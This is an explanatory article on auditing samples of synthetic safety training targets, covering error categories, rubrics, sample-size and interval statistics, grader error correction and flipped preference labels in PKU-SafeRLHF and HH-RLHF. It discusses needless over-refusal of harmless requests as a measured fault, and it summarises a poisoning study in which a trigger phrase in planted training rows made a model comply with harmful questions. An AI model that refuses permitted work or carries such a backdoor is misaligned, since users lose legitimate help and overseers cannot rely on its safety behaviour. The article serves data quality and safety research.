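# Sample audits of synthetic safety training targets, and what they can establish

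## What a safety training target is and what an audit checks

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it on examples of how to respond to people, some of which concern safety. One example might pair a request for a forged document with a refusal, while another might pair a question about gutting a fish with an ordinary answer. The response in each example is a training target, or target, meaning the text that training pushes the model to produce for that prompt.

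Developers often have another language model write the targets, since the datasets can be large. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own dataset with public safety datasets that range from about 1,000 to 334,000 rows. Few teams could read the larger ones closely, so a target audit checks only a sample. Before training, someone compares each sampled target with a written rubric and counts the faults.

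### How developers make and use targets

The usual pipeline is to collect prompts, generate responses, filter them and train on those that remain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, describes a recent version. Reflection collected direct harmful requests, jailbreak attempts (prompts built to get round a model's safety training) and harmless requests that look harmful. It gave its safety policy to a generator, the model that writes the targets, and sampled several answers to each prompt, along with the reasoning for each. A judge model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A separate model then rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy, and Reflection removed the policy from the prompt before training.

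The rewriting comes after the judging, so the audit should read the rewritten version, which is what the model trains on. In conversations with several turns, only the last response is a target. Earlier turns may contain harmful text that the developers left in on purpose to teach the model to recover from it, and an auditor who grades the whole row will wrongly report that text as an error.

Other pipelines filter with a guard model, which is a grader trained to classify prompts and responses as harmful, safe or refused. The *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) report describes a last step in which a content-moderation classifier of this kind removes any response it flags as unsafe. A needless refusal would normally pass this filter, because it is seldom unsafe. Some of the data used to train guard models is also machine-written. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) generated synthetic refusals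 and jailbreak patterns to train its guard model.

The simpler way to use a target is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard loss, the quantity that training makes small. For a single example it is

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the target, and π is the probability that the model assigns to that token given everything before it. The loss falls as the model gives the target's own wording a higher probability. No term measures whether the response is a good one, so a harmful target pulls on the model in the same way as a correct one. Nor does it take many targets to change behaviour. The same paper cites earlier work in which refusals making up about 5% of the training data were often enough to produce safe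 responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

In preference training, each prompt comes with two responses, one marked "chosen" and one "rejected", and the model learns to favour the chosen one. Some developers fit a separate reward model to these pairs and use its scores in reinforcement learning. Others train on the pairs directly, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) report describes how its developers built pairs for a reward model. For harmful prompts, they chose a safe response over an unsafe one, and for safe prompts, they chose an answer that had passed a moderation classifier over a refusal made from a template. The chosen response is the target. The rejected response is bad by design, so harmful text in it is not an error unless someone has swapped the labels.

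Some prompts never reach the finished dataset. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes safety data for the Apertus models, reports that most harmful prompts yielded no preference pair, because the fine-tuned model never complied with them and the developers did not import harmful answers from another model. An auditor who samples only the finished pairs will miss this coverage gap. To find the missing prompts, the auditor has to compare the finished dataset with the original prompt list.

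### The error categories

We can sort most targets by whether the model should refuse or answer the prompt under the developer's policy, and by whether the target refuses or answers. The table uses two example prompts. One asks for a forged doctor's note, which the imagined policy forbids. The other is a question about blowing up a balloon, which *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses to illustrate a needless refusal.

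| | Target refuses | Target answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy calls for refusal: "Write me a fake doctor's note" | Correct refusal: it declines | Unsafe compliance: it writes the note |
| Policy calls for an answer: "How do I blow up a balloon?" | Over-refusing target: it declines | Correct answer: it explains how to inflate one |

Two more categories cover the remaining rows. A target is ambiguous when an auditor cannot classify it with the rubric because the prompt, the response or the policy is unclear. For example, a user asks how to open a locked car without saying whose it is, and the policy allows help only for owners. A target is format-invalid when it is unusable as written, such as an answer that breaks off after "Stretch the neck of the balloon over".

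The right-hand column needs care because a target can "answer" a harmful prompt without giving any harmful help, for instance by discussing the subject in general terms. The Beam developers count every answered harmful request as a failure in their own tests, a rule they describe as deliberately conservative. A response can also contain both a refusal and unsafe material, as Lyu and Rahmani (2026) point out in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. An auditor checking for unsafe compliance therefore has to ask whether the text gives the help that the policy withholds, whether or not it includes an apology.

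### A basic rubric

An auditor can work through each sampled row in this order:

1. Check that the row is complete and readable. If not, label it format-invalid and stop.
2. Decide from the prompt, and any earlier turns, what the policy requires.
3. Classify what the response does.
4. Record the passage and the policy clause that decided the label.
5. Send disagreements and unclear cases to adjudication, where a further reader or a discussion fixes the final label.

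The second step draws on two sets of rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a content policy, which defines which requests are unsafe, from a behaviour policy, which defines how the model should respond to each kind. In the paper's example policies, some requests call for a brief apology and a statement of inability. A request for self-harm methods calls for a softer refusal that acknowledges the person's emotional state. A request to classify hateful text, rather than write it, may call for plain compliance. Gaps in such rules show up in the labels. In one of the paper's experiments, some annotators preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere.

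Auditors judge the prompt before the response because seeing a firm refusal first may lead them to look for harm in the question. Language models are susceptible to a similar bias. Lyu and Rahmani avoid it by labelling each prompt once, from its text alone, and reusing that label for every candidate response.

The third step is easy to leave out by accident. Li and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 rows from the half of their dataset meant to reduce over-refusal, and a professional annotator judged 91% of the prompts to be harmless and likely to provoke a refusal. The language model that rewrote the prompts had also written the responses, but this check did not grade them. An audit of the targets would have had to grade the responses too.

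If the evidence for a label is recorded, a second person can check the label without starting again, provided they can find the row. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports two versions of a dataset, one with 40,401 retained rows and one with 40,293. Their rows no longer lined up, and nobody could compare them row by row without the original build history. The same paper describes a manual inspection of model responses, by default ten per test set, and reports that the procedure had no independent reviewer, no agreement statistic and no way of resolving disagreements. Such a check can find obvious faults, but it cannot distinguish a fault in the material from a reviewer's mistake.

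Adjudication can be simple. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had two people label every model response, and three authors discussed each disagreement until they had a final label. An audit can either allow "ambiguous" as a final label or rule it out. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) require every borderline response to be labelled safe or unsafe in the end. This gives a cleaner number but hides how many cases were close. An audit meant to improve the policy as well as the data should report the unsettled cases.

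### Partial refusals and safe alternatives

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Its results show how much an over-refusal rate can depend on whether partial refusals are counted. Röttger and colleagues classify responses as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A response that warns against "killing time" at an airport and then suggests ways to pass the time is a partial refusal. Llama 2, a Meta model, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when run with its original standing instructions, and partly refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38% if only full refusals count, or 59.6% if partial refusals count too. On the prompts with figurative language, the two rates are 12% and 80%.

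Developers disagree about how to classify safe alternatives. Röttger and colleagues count a response that offers only an alternative (decorate the piñata instead of smashing it) as a full refusal. The Beam developers call it a pivot, and score it as a pass on a harmful request and a failure on a harmless one. Yuan and colleagues want the generator to choose among a direct answer, a refusal with redirection, and high-level guidance that leaves out the operational detail. *Nemotron 3 Super* likewise lists answering only the benign part of a request. Under policies like these, a partial answer may be what the developers wanted, and a rubric with only two categories would force the auditor to misclassify it.

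Annotators disagree more when they have more labels to choose from. The Beam developers had three people label each of 600 prompt-response pairs and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.6 with the full set of labels and 0.8 after the developers merged refusals with pivots, so people evidently find those two hard to tell apart. It seems sensible to record them separately, merge them wherever the policy treats them alike, and put little weight on the exact split.

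### A denominator for each error

Unsafe compliance can occur only when the prompt calls for refusal, and over-refusal only when it calls for an answer, so the two rates need different denominators. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 usable rows, 100 with prompts that call for refusal and 900 with prompts that call for an answer, and finds 5 cases of unsafe compliance and 18 over-refusing targets. The unsafe compliance rate is 5 in 100, or 5%, and the over-refusal rate is 18 in 900, or 2%. Dividing both counts by 1,000 would give 0.5% and 1.8%, which would make unsafe compliance look like the smaller problem.

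A pooled error rate also moves when nothing about the targets has changed. Let h be the share of prompts that call for refusal, u the rate of unsafe compliance among them, and o the rate of over-refusing targets among the rest. Then

pooled error rate = h·u + (1 − h)·o

which comes to 2.3% in the example. Reverse the mix, with 900 harmful prompts and 100 permissible ones, keep the generator exactly as good as before, and the same formula gives 4.7%. Real mixes can be lopsided in that direction: the Beam developers used one harmless task for every five harmful ones in the safety part of their reinforcement learning.

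The other two categories use different denominators. Format-invalid targets are measured as a share of all sampled rows. A row with an unclear prompt belongs in neither the 100 nor the 900, and counts as a share of all usable rows. If the prompt clearly calls for refusal and only the response is unclear, the row stays among the 100. Three such rows in the example would put the unsafe compliance rate between 5% and 8%.

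Auditors should treat borderline prompts as a separate stratum, a subgroup sampled and reported on its own. The finished Beam model did worse on such prompts. It complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but 70.8% of permissible ones in a grey area, and it refused or pivoted on 94.7% of clearly harmful requests but 83.4% of those with ambiguous intent or a benign-looking frame. If a generator also makes more errors on borderline prompts, a sample made up mostly of easy ones will make its overall error rate look too low.

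### What a program can check

A program can check every row for some faults, without a reader and with very little computation. Lyu and Rahmani had a language model label prompts in a fixed format. Their parser accepted an output only if generation had stopped normally before the token limit and the text was a single JSON object (a standard structured format) with the six required fields. It rejected duplicate keys, extra fields and unknown topic values. A script can check training targets in a similar way for empty responses, missing fields, rows that hit the length limit and preference pairs whose two sides are identical.

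Passing a format check shows that a row has the right form. A human or model must read the response to notice that it stopped normally but left out half the answer, or that it is fluent but answers a different question. Searching for stock refusal phrases takes little enough compute to cover a whole dataset and helps sort rows into strata, but it cannot distinguish a justified refusal from a needless one. A guard model can also grade every row, but it makes mistakes, and if the same model has already filtered the data, the audit will tend to miss whatever the filter missed.

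### Inspecting data and testing a model

All of this concerns text that exists before training. In a benchmark evaluation, the developer runs the trained model on a fixed set of prompts kept out of training and grades its responses. XSTest is one such benchmark for over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger one, with 80,000 safe prompts that models are liable to refuse, about 1,000 especially hard ones and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. These tests give the over-refusal rate, which is the share of safe test prompts that a model refuses. That rate describes the model, while the share of over-refusing targets describes the data.

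A trained model's behavior can change even when the safety data stay fixed. In early versions of Beam, the developers enlarged the model trained on the safety data from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) without changing the training data or recipe. Its over-refusal rate fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and its pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A target audit would have given the same result for both sizes.

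Later training changes the behaviour again. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the release model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging the model with a second one trained for other skills then lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. All four figures are relative changes.

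## How many targets to check: a worked example with 40,000 rows

Suppose a developer has 40,000 safety targets: 8,000 for harmful prompts, 28,000 for benign ones and 4,000 for borderline ones. At two minutes a row, one person would need about eight months to read them all, so an auditor draws some at random and grades each against the rubric. A row is bad if its target is unsafe compliance or an over-refusal. We assume for now that the auditor makes no mistakes.

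### When the sample is clean

The auditor reads 300 rows and finds nothing wrong. Some of the other 39,700 may still be bad, and the size of the sample limits how many. If a share p of the set is bad, one randomly drawn row is good with probability 1 − p, and n such rows are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

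upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, meaning a bound computed this way falls below the true rate in at most 5% of samples.

| Rows read, all clean | Upper bound on the error rate | Bad rows still possible in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 1,180 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 120 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | about 40 |

Medicine has a shortcut for this, the "rule of three", which puts the bound at 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. They say it applies to samples above 30 and credit it to Hanley, who had written about such cases with Lippman-Hand in 1983. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up.

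Rare faults take a lot of reading to rule out, since halving the bound requires twice as many rows. If 40 of the 40,000 rows are bad, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing one of them. The size of the dataset hardly affects the bound. A clean sample of 300 from a set of four million would also give 0.99%, but that set could contain nearly 40,000 bad rows. The formula overstates the reading required only when the sample is a sizeable part of the set. Because the auditor never reads the same row twice, about 2,885 clean rows would be enough instead of 2,995.

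Requiring a sample with no errors can also reject good data. If the true rate is 0.2%, well below the 1% that the auditor wants to rule out, 300 rows will still include at least one bad one 45% of the time. The auditor can allow for this by reading more rows and accepting a few errors. No errors in 299 rows, at most one in 473 and at most two in 628 all keep the bound at or below 1%, and data with a true rate of 0.2% passes the 628-row plan 87% of the time. The auditor has to choose the plan before reading any rows, because someone who finds an error at row 290 and then reads on until the figures look better will pass bad data more often than the intended 5% of the time.

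The bound is also a poor estimate of the actual error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that a cautious upper bound may backfire when people use it in later predictions or decisions. It recommends starting from a prior, a distribution that expresses what one already knew, and notes that priors meant to express no knowledge can give conflicting estimates. After 300 clean rows, for example, two common ones (the uniform and the Jeffreys prior) give expected error rates of 0.33% and 0.17%, or about 130 and 66 bad rows in the 40,000. A developer usually has more useful prior information than these assume. If the generator's previous batch had 10 errors in 1,000 rows and the pipeline has not changed, pooling the two samples gives 10 in 1,300, or 0.8%.

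### When the sample contains errors

Most audits find something, and the task is then to estimate a rate. To get within a margin d of the true rate p, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The formula requires a guess at the rate, p. It gives 385 rows for a rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, and 1,522 rows for a rate near 1% and a margin of 0.5 points. An auditor with no idea of the rate can use 50%, which requires the largest sample for a given margin, and read 1,068 rows for a margin of 3 points.

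This formula rests on a bell-curve approximation that works badly for rare errors. Suppose the auditor finds 3 bad rows in 300. The textbook interval, 1% plus or minus 1.1 points, starts below zero, and with no bad rows it would shrink to nothing and suggest that the set is perfect. The Wilson interval avoids both faults. For k errors in n rows, with z = 1.96, its ends are

(k + z²/2 ± z·√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

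For 3 in 300 this gives 0.34% to 2.90%, or between about 140 and 1,160 bad rows in the set. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary. Here it runs from 0.21% to 2.89%. Either interval is adequate for an audit report, but the 1% figure alone is not, because the true number of bad rows could plausibly be several times higher or lower than the 400 it implies.

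Comparing two batches takes more reading than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂, an auditor needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

rows from each. If the developer hopes that a new prompt for the generator has cut errors from 2% to 1%, that is about 2,300 rows from the old batch and 2,300 from the new one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes the same point about tests of trained models, where researchers often report changes between rates below 1%. Telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

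### Strata and weights

A random sample of 300 rows from this set will include about 60 with harmful prompts, and only those 60 provide evidence about unsafe compliance. If they are all clean, the upper bound on the unsafe compliance rate is 4.9%, or about 390 of the 8,000 rows with harmful prompts. The 0.99% bound applies only to the pooled rate, and nearly all the bad rows it allows could be harmful answers. The sample will also include about 30 rows with borderline prompts, which give an upper bound of 9.5% if they are all clean.

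The remedy is to sample each stratum separately. Splitting the 300 equally gives 100 harmful, 100 benign and 100 borderline rows, and a clean result bounds each rate at 2.95%. Bringing all three bounds below 1% takes 299 clean rows from each stratum, or 897 in total. Since each bound can fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the three fails can be as high as 14%. An auditor who wants 95% confidence in all three at once can replace 0.05 with 0.05/3 in the formula, which raises the bound for 100 clean rows to 4.0%.

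Equal samples from unequal strata need reweighting before anyone quotes an overall rate. Suppose the auditor finds 2 bad rows among the harmful, 1 among the benign and 9 among the borderline. Adding them up gives 12 in 300, or 4%, but borderline prompts make up a third of the sample and only a tenth of the set. Weighting each rate by its stratum's share gives

0.2 × 2% + 0.7 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 2.0%

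or 800 bad rows where the raw figure implied 1,600. The weights also show where the estimate is fragile. The single benign error stands for 280 rows, while each borderline error stands for 40, so one more mistake among the benign rows would move the total as much as seven more among the borderline ones.

Reweighting works because the auditor knows each row's chance of selection, which isn't the case in a targeted search. Searching for stock refusal phrases under benign prompts, or for topics on which the generator has failed before, will usually find more faults per hour. But if a keyword matches 500 rows and 30 of the 100 that the auditor reads are bad, the 30% applies only to those 500 rows, and the fault rate in the other 39,500 is still unknown. It makes sense to do both a random sample and a targeted search and keep their counts separate.

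### Templates and repeated errors

Generators often fill in templates, so hundreds of rows contain nearly the same prompt and share the same fault. If the auditor draws single rows at random from the whole file, the bounds above still hold for that file, however the errors cluster. They don't hold if the auditor samples rows in groups or applies the bounds to the generator's next batch.

Say the 40,000 rows come from 400 templates, and the auditor picks 30 templates and reads ten rows from each. If a faulty template spoils every row made from it, the second to tenth rows add nothing to the first. The auditor has read 300 rows but has 30 independent observations, and a clean result gives a bound of 9.5% instead of 0.99%. Real cases fall between the extremes. Statisticians express this as a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

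design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of rows per group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With ten rows per template and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 300 rows are worth about 107.

Kaplan measured design effects of 0.9 to 3.0 in six comparisons from tests that asked trained models each question in six paraphrases. At 3.0, an audit of 300 rows would provide about as much information as 100 independent rows. His remedy is to compute intervals using the question as the unit rather than the paraphrase, and an auditor can likewise use the template rather than the row. Clustering helps with repairs, because an auditor who finds one bad row can look for others from the same template.

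### When the grader makes mistakes

Now let a language model grade all 40,000 rows. There is no sampling error left, but the grader will miss some bad rows and flag some good ones. Its sensitivity is the share of bad rows that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good rows that it passes. Flags come from both groups:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

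Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and it flags 3% of the rows. The estimated true rate is 0.01 / 0.78, or 1.3%, less than half the flagged rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
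|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rows | 410 | 103 | 513 |
| Good rows | 790 | 38,697 | 39,487 |
| All rows | 1,200 | 38,800 | 40,000 |

Two thirds of the flags are false alarms, because 2% of a large number of good rows exceeds 80% of a small number of bad ones. The estimate depends heavily on specificity. A specificity of 99% would give an estimate of 2.5%, and 97% would give zero. Changing the sensitivity from 80% to 90% only moves the estimate from 1.3% to 1.1%. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical tests, gives a more extreme case. For a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000, a false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000 means that only 4.9% of positive results are correct. Lowering the sensitivity to 90% reduces that to 4.5%.

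Nobody knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. A developer has to estimate them by having people label some rows that the grader has also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry that uncertainty into the result. In the notation of this example, with f for the flagged rate, θ for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of bad and good rows that people labelled, the variance of the estimate is approximately

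[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 100 labelled rows of each kind, the 1.3% estimate has a margin of 3.5 points either way, which makes it nearly useless. Almost all of that margin comes from the specificity term. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot of about ten rows of each kind, then putting most of the remaining effort into whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. With 1,000 good rows and 100 bad ones, the margin falls to 1.1 points.

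That is still worse than the margin of about 0.7 points that people would get by labelling 1,100 random rows without the grader. The paper works out when a corrected grader beats human labels alone, and in this example it does not, because errors are rare and the grader has an ordinary false-alarm rate. The correction also assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on the labelled rows as on the dataset. The labelled rows can contain a much higher share of bad rows than the dataset does, which helps when bad rows are scarce, but choosing blatant ones would make the grader look more sensitive than it is.

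A better use of the same 1,100 human labels is to stratify the sample by the grader's verdict. People read 300 of the 1,200 flagged rows and 800 of the 38,800 that passed. Suppose they find 103 bad rows in the first group and 2 in the second. Scaling each count to its full group gives 412 plus 97, or 509 bad rows. The estimated rate is again 1.3%, and the margin is now roughly 0.4 percentage points. This method needs no separate estimate of the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

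The 800 rows drawn at random from those that passed are needed to estimate how many bad rows the grader missed. Checking only the flagged rows would confirm about 412 bad ones, but that count would be the same whether the grader caught 80% of the bad rows and missed about 100, or caught 40% and missed about 600.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) addresses such concerns with a checklist for anyone who publishes model-graded figures. The checklist includes whether the rate is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, what kinds of randomness the interval covers, and the grader's estimated sensitivity and specificity. It also includes a justification for using one set of human labels to correct results for several models. This matters when comparing two generators, because if the grader is more lenient towards one writing style, applying the same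 correction to both could make the worse generator look cleaner, especially when the two are close.

### Two published audits

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, audited synthetic answers to questions about studying abroad. The audit looked for factual errors, but the same statistics apply to safety targets. Google's older Gemini 1.0 Pro model had written 2,676 conversations, and Hosen trained a model on most of them before checking their content. He later drew 40 training answers at random and had a language model grade them against external sources. Eleven contained a clear factual error, which is 27.5%, with a Wilson interval of 16% to 43%. Including less certain errors raised the count to 16, or 40%, with an interval of 26% to 55%.

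Forty rows would be far too few to show that the data is clean, since even a sample with no failures would leave an upper bound of 7.2% on the failure rate. But if the grader's labels are correct, this sample is enough to show that the true rate is very unlikely to be below 10%, and a developer could stop checking there and fix the generator. All of the conversations had passed the automatic format checks.

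The interval accounts only for sampling error. Hosen acknowledges that nobody checked the grader's verdicts by hand, and the grader's mistakes could matter as much as the sample size. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, the corrected estimate would be 12.5%. Hosen's pipeline also filled in question templates by combining countries, degrees and universities without checking that the combinations made sense. As a result, the generator wrote entry requirements for courses that do not exist, such as a data science master's at Harvard Medical School. Because such errors share a source, 40 answers are a weaker guide to the next batch than 40 independent answers would be.

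In *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026), a clinician read 60 items from an early version of a medical training set and rejected 10 (16.7%, interval 9% to 28%). Four contained an unsafe recommendation (6.7%, interval 3% to 16%) and six a factual error. Two language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, graded the same items, and each found 3 of the 6 factual errors and 2 of the 4 unsafe recommendations.

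The grader caught 3 of the 6 bad rows, which is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 19% to 81%. Random audits of fairly good data give imprecise estimates of sensitivity because they turn up too few errors. A developer who wants a better estimate has to collect bad rows on purpose.

In response to the audit, the developers regenerated truncated answers and dropped items for which the answering model never reached the reference answer. They then had Gemini and Gemma grade 200 rows from each of the four parts of the final dataset. Gemini flagged 24% of the sampled rows in one part, a set of synthetic patient cases, but that part makes up less than 5% of the data. Weighted by the size of each part, the overall flag rates were 12.2% for Gemini and 9.7% for Gemma.

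The correction method can fail, as it does with those figures. On the clinician's 60 items, Gemini flagged 9 of the 10 rejected ones and passed 33 of the 50 accepted ones, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 66%. With a flagged rate of 12.2%, the formula then gives an impossible error rate of −39%. A grader with a specificity of 66% should flag at least a third of any dataset, even a perfect one, so Gemini must have been passing good rows far more often in the final version than in the early one. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the interval around 33 in 50 extends only to 78%. The graders' error rates had evidently changed along with the items. Because the clinician had read only the early version, we cannot tell from the drop in flags how much the data improved. It would have helped if the clinician had also read 60 items from the final version.

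### What error rate is tolerable

All of this assumes that the auditor has a rate in mind, such as 1%. A sensible limit depends on what bad targets do to the trained model, which Kaplan measured. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before answering, on 6,000 medical questions. He kept the questions and the amount of training fixed and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100%. He asked each version 240 new medical questions and tested it on prompts about self-interest, such as ones that check whether it would decline resources its task did not need. He did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, but tested fewer shares of harmful answers.

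| Share of harmful answers in training | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Llama | 0.4% | not run | not run | 26% | 40% | 53% |
| Change in self-interest score, Qwen, reasoning off (points) | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
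| Change in self-interest score, Qwen, reasoning on (points) | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |

With reasoning off, harm rises steadily with the share of harmful answers in the training data. With reasoning on, the same weights appear almost unaffected until that share reaches 90%, so a developer who tested only that setting might conclude that the model tolerates training data with many harmful answers. The true figures for medical harm are also higher than the table shows. In a check on 200 questions with known answers, the grader caught 77% of the harmful answers and raised no false alarms. Dividing by 0.77 corrects for the harmful answers it missed and raises the 54% figure to about 70%.

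The evidence is weaker for rates below 5%, the range an auditor would most like to know about. Kaplan trained versions with 1%, 5% and 7.5% harmful answers, but reports their self-interest scores only with reasoning on, which hides most of the change. None of these scores changed detectably. The test could reliably detect shifts of about 3 points, and the interval at 1% runs from a fall of 4.2 points to a rise of 1.5. Even the fall of 4.7 points at 25% with reasoning off is within the noise. These results don't support treating 1% as harmless.

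A percentage may be the wrong unit. In Kaplan's design, the number of harmful answers and their share rise together, so it cannot separate their effects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the two independently. They planted documents in pretraining data that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough to teach this behavior and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

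They found the same pattern in safety fine-tuning. The planted rows paired harmful questions containing a trigger with harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply whenever the trigger appeared, but still refused harmful questions without it. The effect depended on the number of planted rows, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to accidental errors, because they seldom share a trigger or teach one consistent lesson. The finding is still evidence against treating a fixed percentage of bad rows as safe at any scale. Suppose 250 bad rows were enough to teach some unwanted behaviour. In the set of 40,000, they would be 0.6% of the data, and a random sample of 300 would contain at least one of them 85% of the time. In a set of 400,000, the same 250 rows might teach the same behaviour, but a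 sample of 300 would contain at least one of them only 17% of the time.

Developers should therefore set a maximum number of faulty rows for each of the kinds of fault that worry them most. A team might accept 300 needless refusals in 28,000 benign rows, and a moderate sample can check that limit. If the team will accept at most ten answers that give real help with a serious crime, no random sample of practical size can show that the set complies. The team would have to run a grader over all 8,000 harmful rows, have people read everything flagged, and sample the rest to estimate how many the grader missed.

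## Unsafe answers marked as preferred: PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF

A large sample is little help if the auditor checks each row against the wrong question. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) needed DPO preference pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. They took 92,840 pairs from the widely used PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF datasets, had a language model grade both responses in each pair, and kept only 10,931. Many of the discarded pairs were probably labelled correctly under the original instructions, which had asked annotators a different question.

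### Who wrote and labelled the responses

Language models wrote the responses in both datasets, and people chose between them. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used three versions of Alpaca, a family of small instruction-following models built on Meta's Llama. It did not use finished chat models, which usually have safety training. Models also wrote 77.6% of the 44,600 prompts, instructed to write questions that a language model should not answer. Twenty-eight annotators then labelled each response safe or unsafe across 19 harm categories, and compared pairs of responses separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. GPT-4 gave them a suggested label and an analysis to start from.

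In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, people wrote the prompts as well. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset's two parts. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, with no definition of harm.

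Both datasets pair synthetic responses with human preferences, though GPT-4 influenced the preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF. Nobody wrote the responses as examples for a model to imitate.

### What the grader found

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each response safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The model graded 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and the 49,388 pairs in HH-RLHF that have a single user message. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) counts 83,400 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, so the model graded about half of that dataset.

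In PKU-SafeRLHF, the grader marked 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe and 2.1% of the rejected ones safe. In HH-RLHF, it marked 6.6% of the chosen responses unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected ones safe. Kumar and colleagues kept 6,962 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 3,969 from HH-RLHF and released them together as PiKacHHU.

The paper describes the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted, but its own counts suggest otherwise. An inverted pair has both an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one, while the filter removed pairs with either fault. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of pairs had an unsafe chosen response and 2.1% had a safe rejected one. If no pair had both faults, 15.7% would have remained. Since 16.0% remained, about 0.3% must have had both. The same calculation fills in the rest of the table.

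| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
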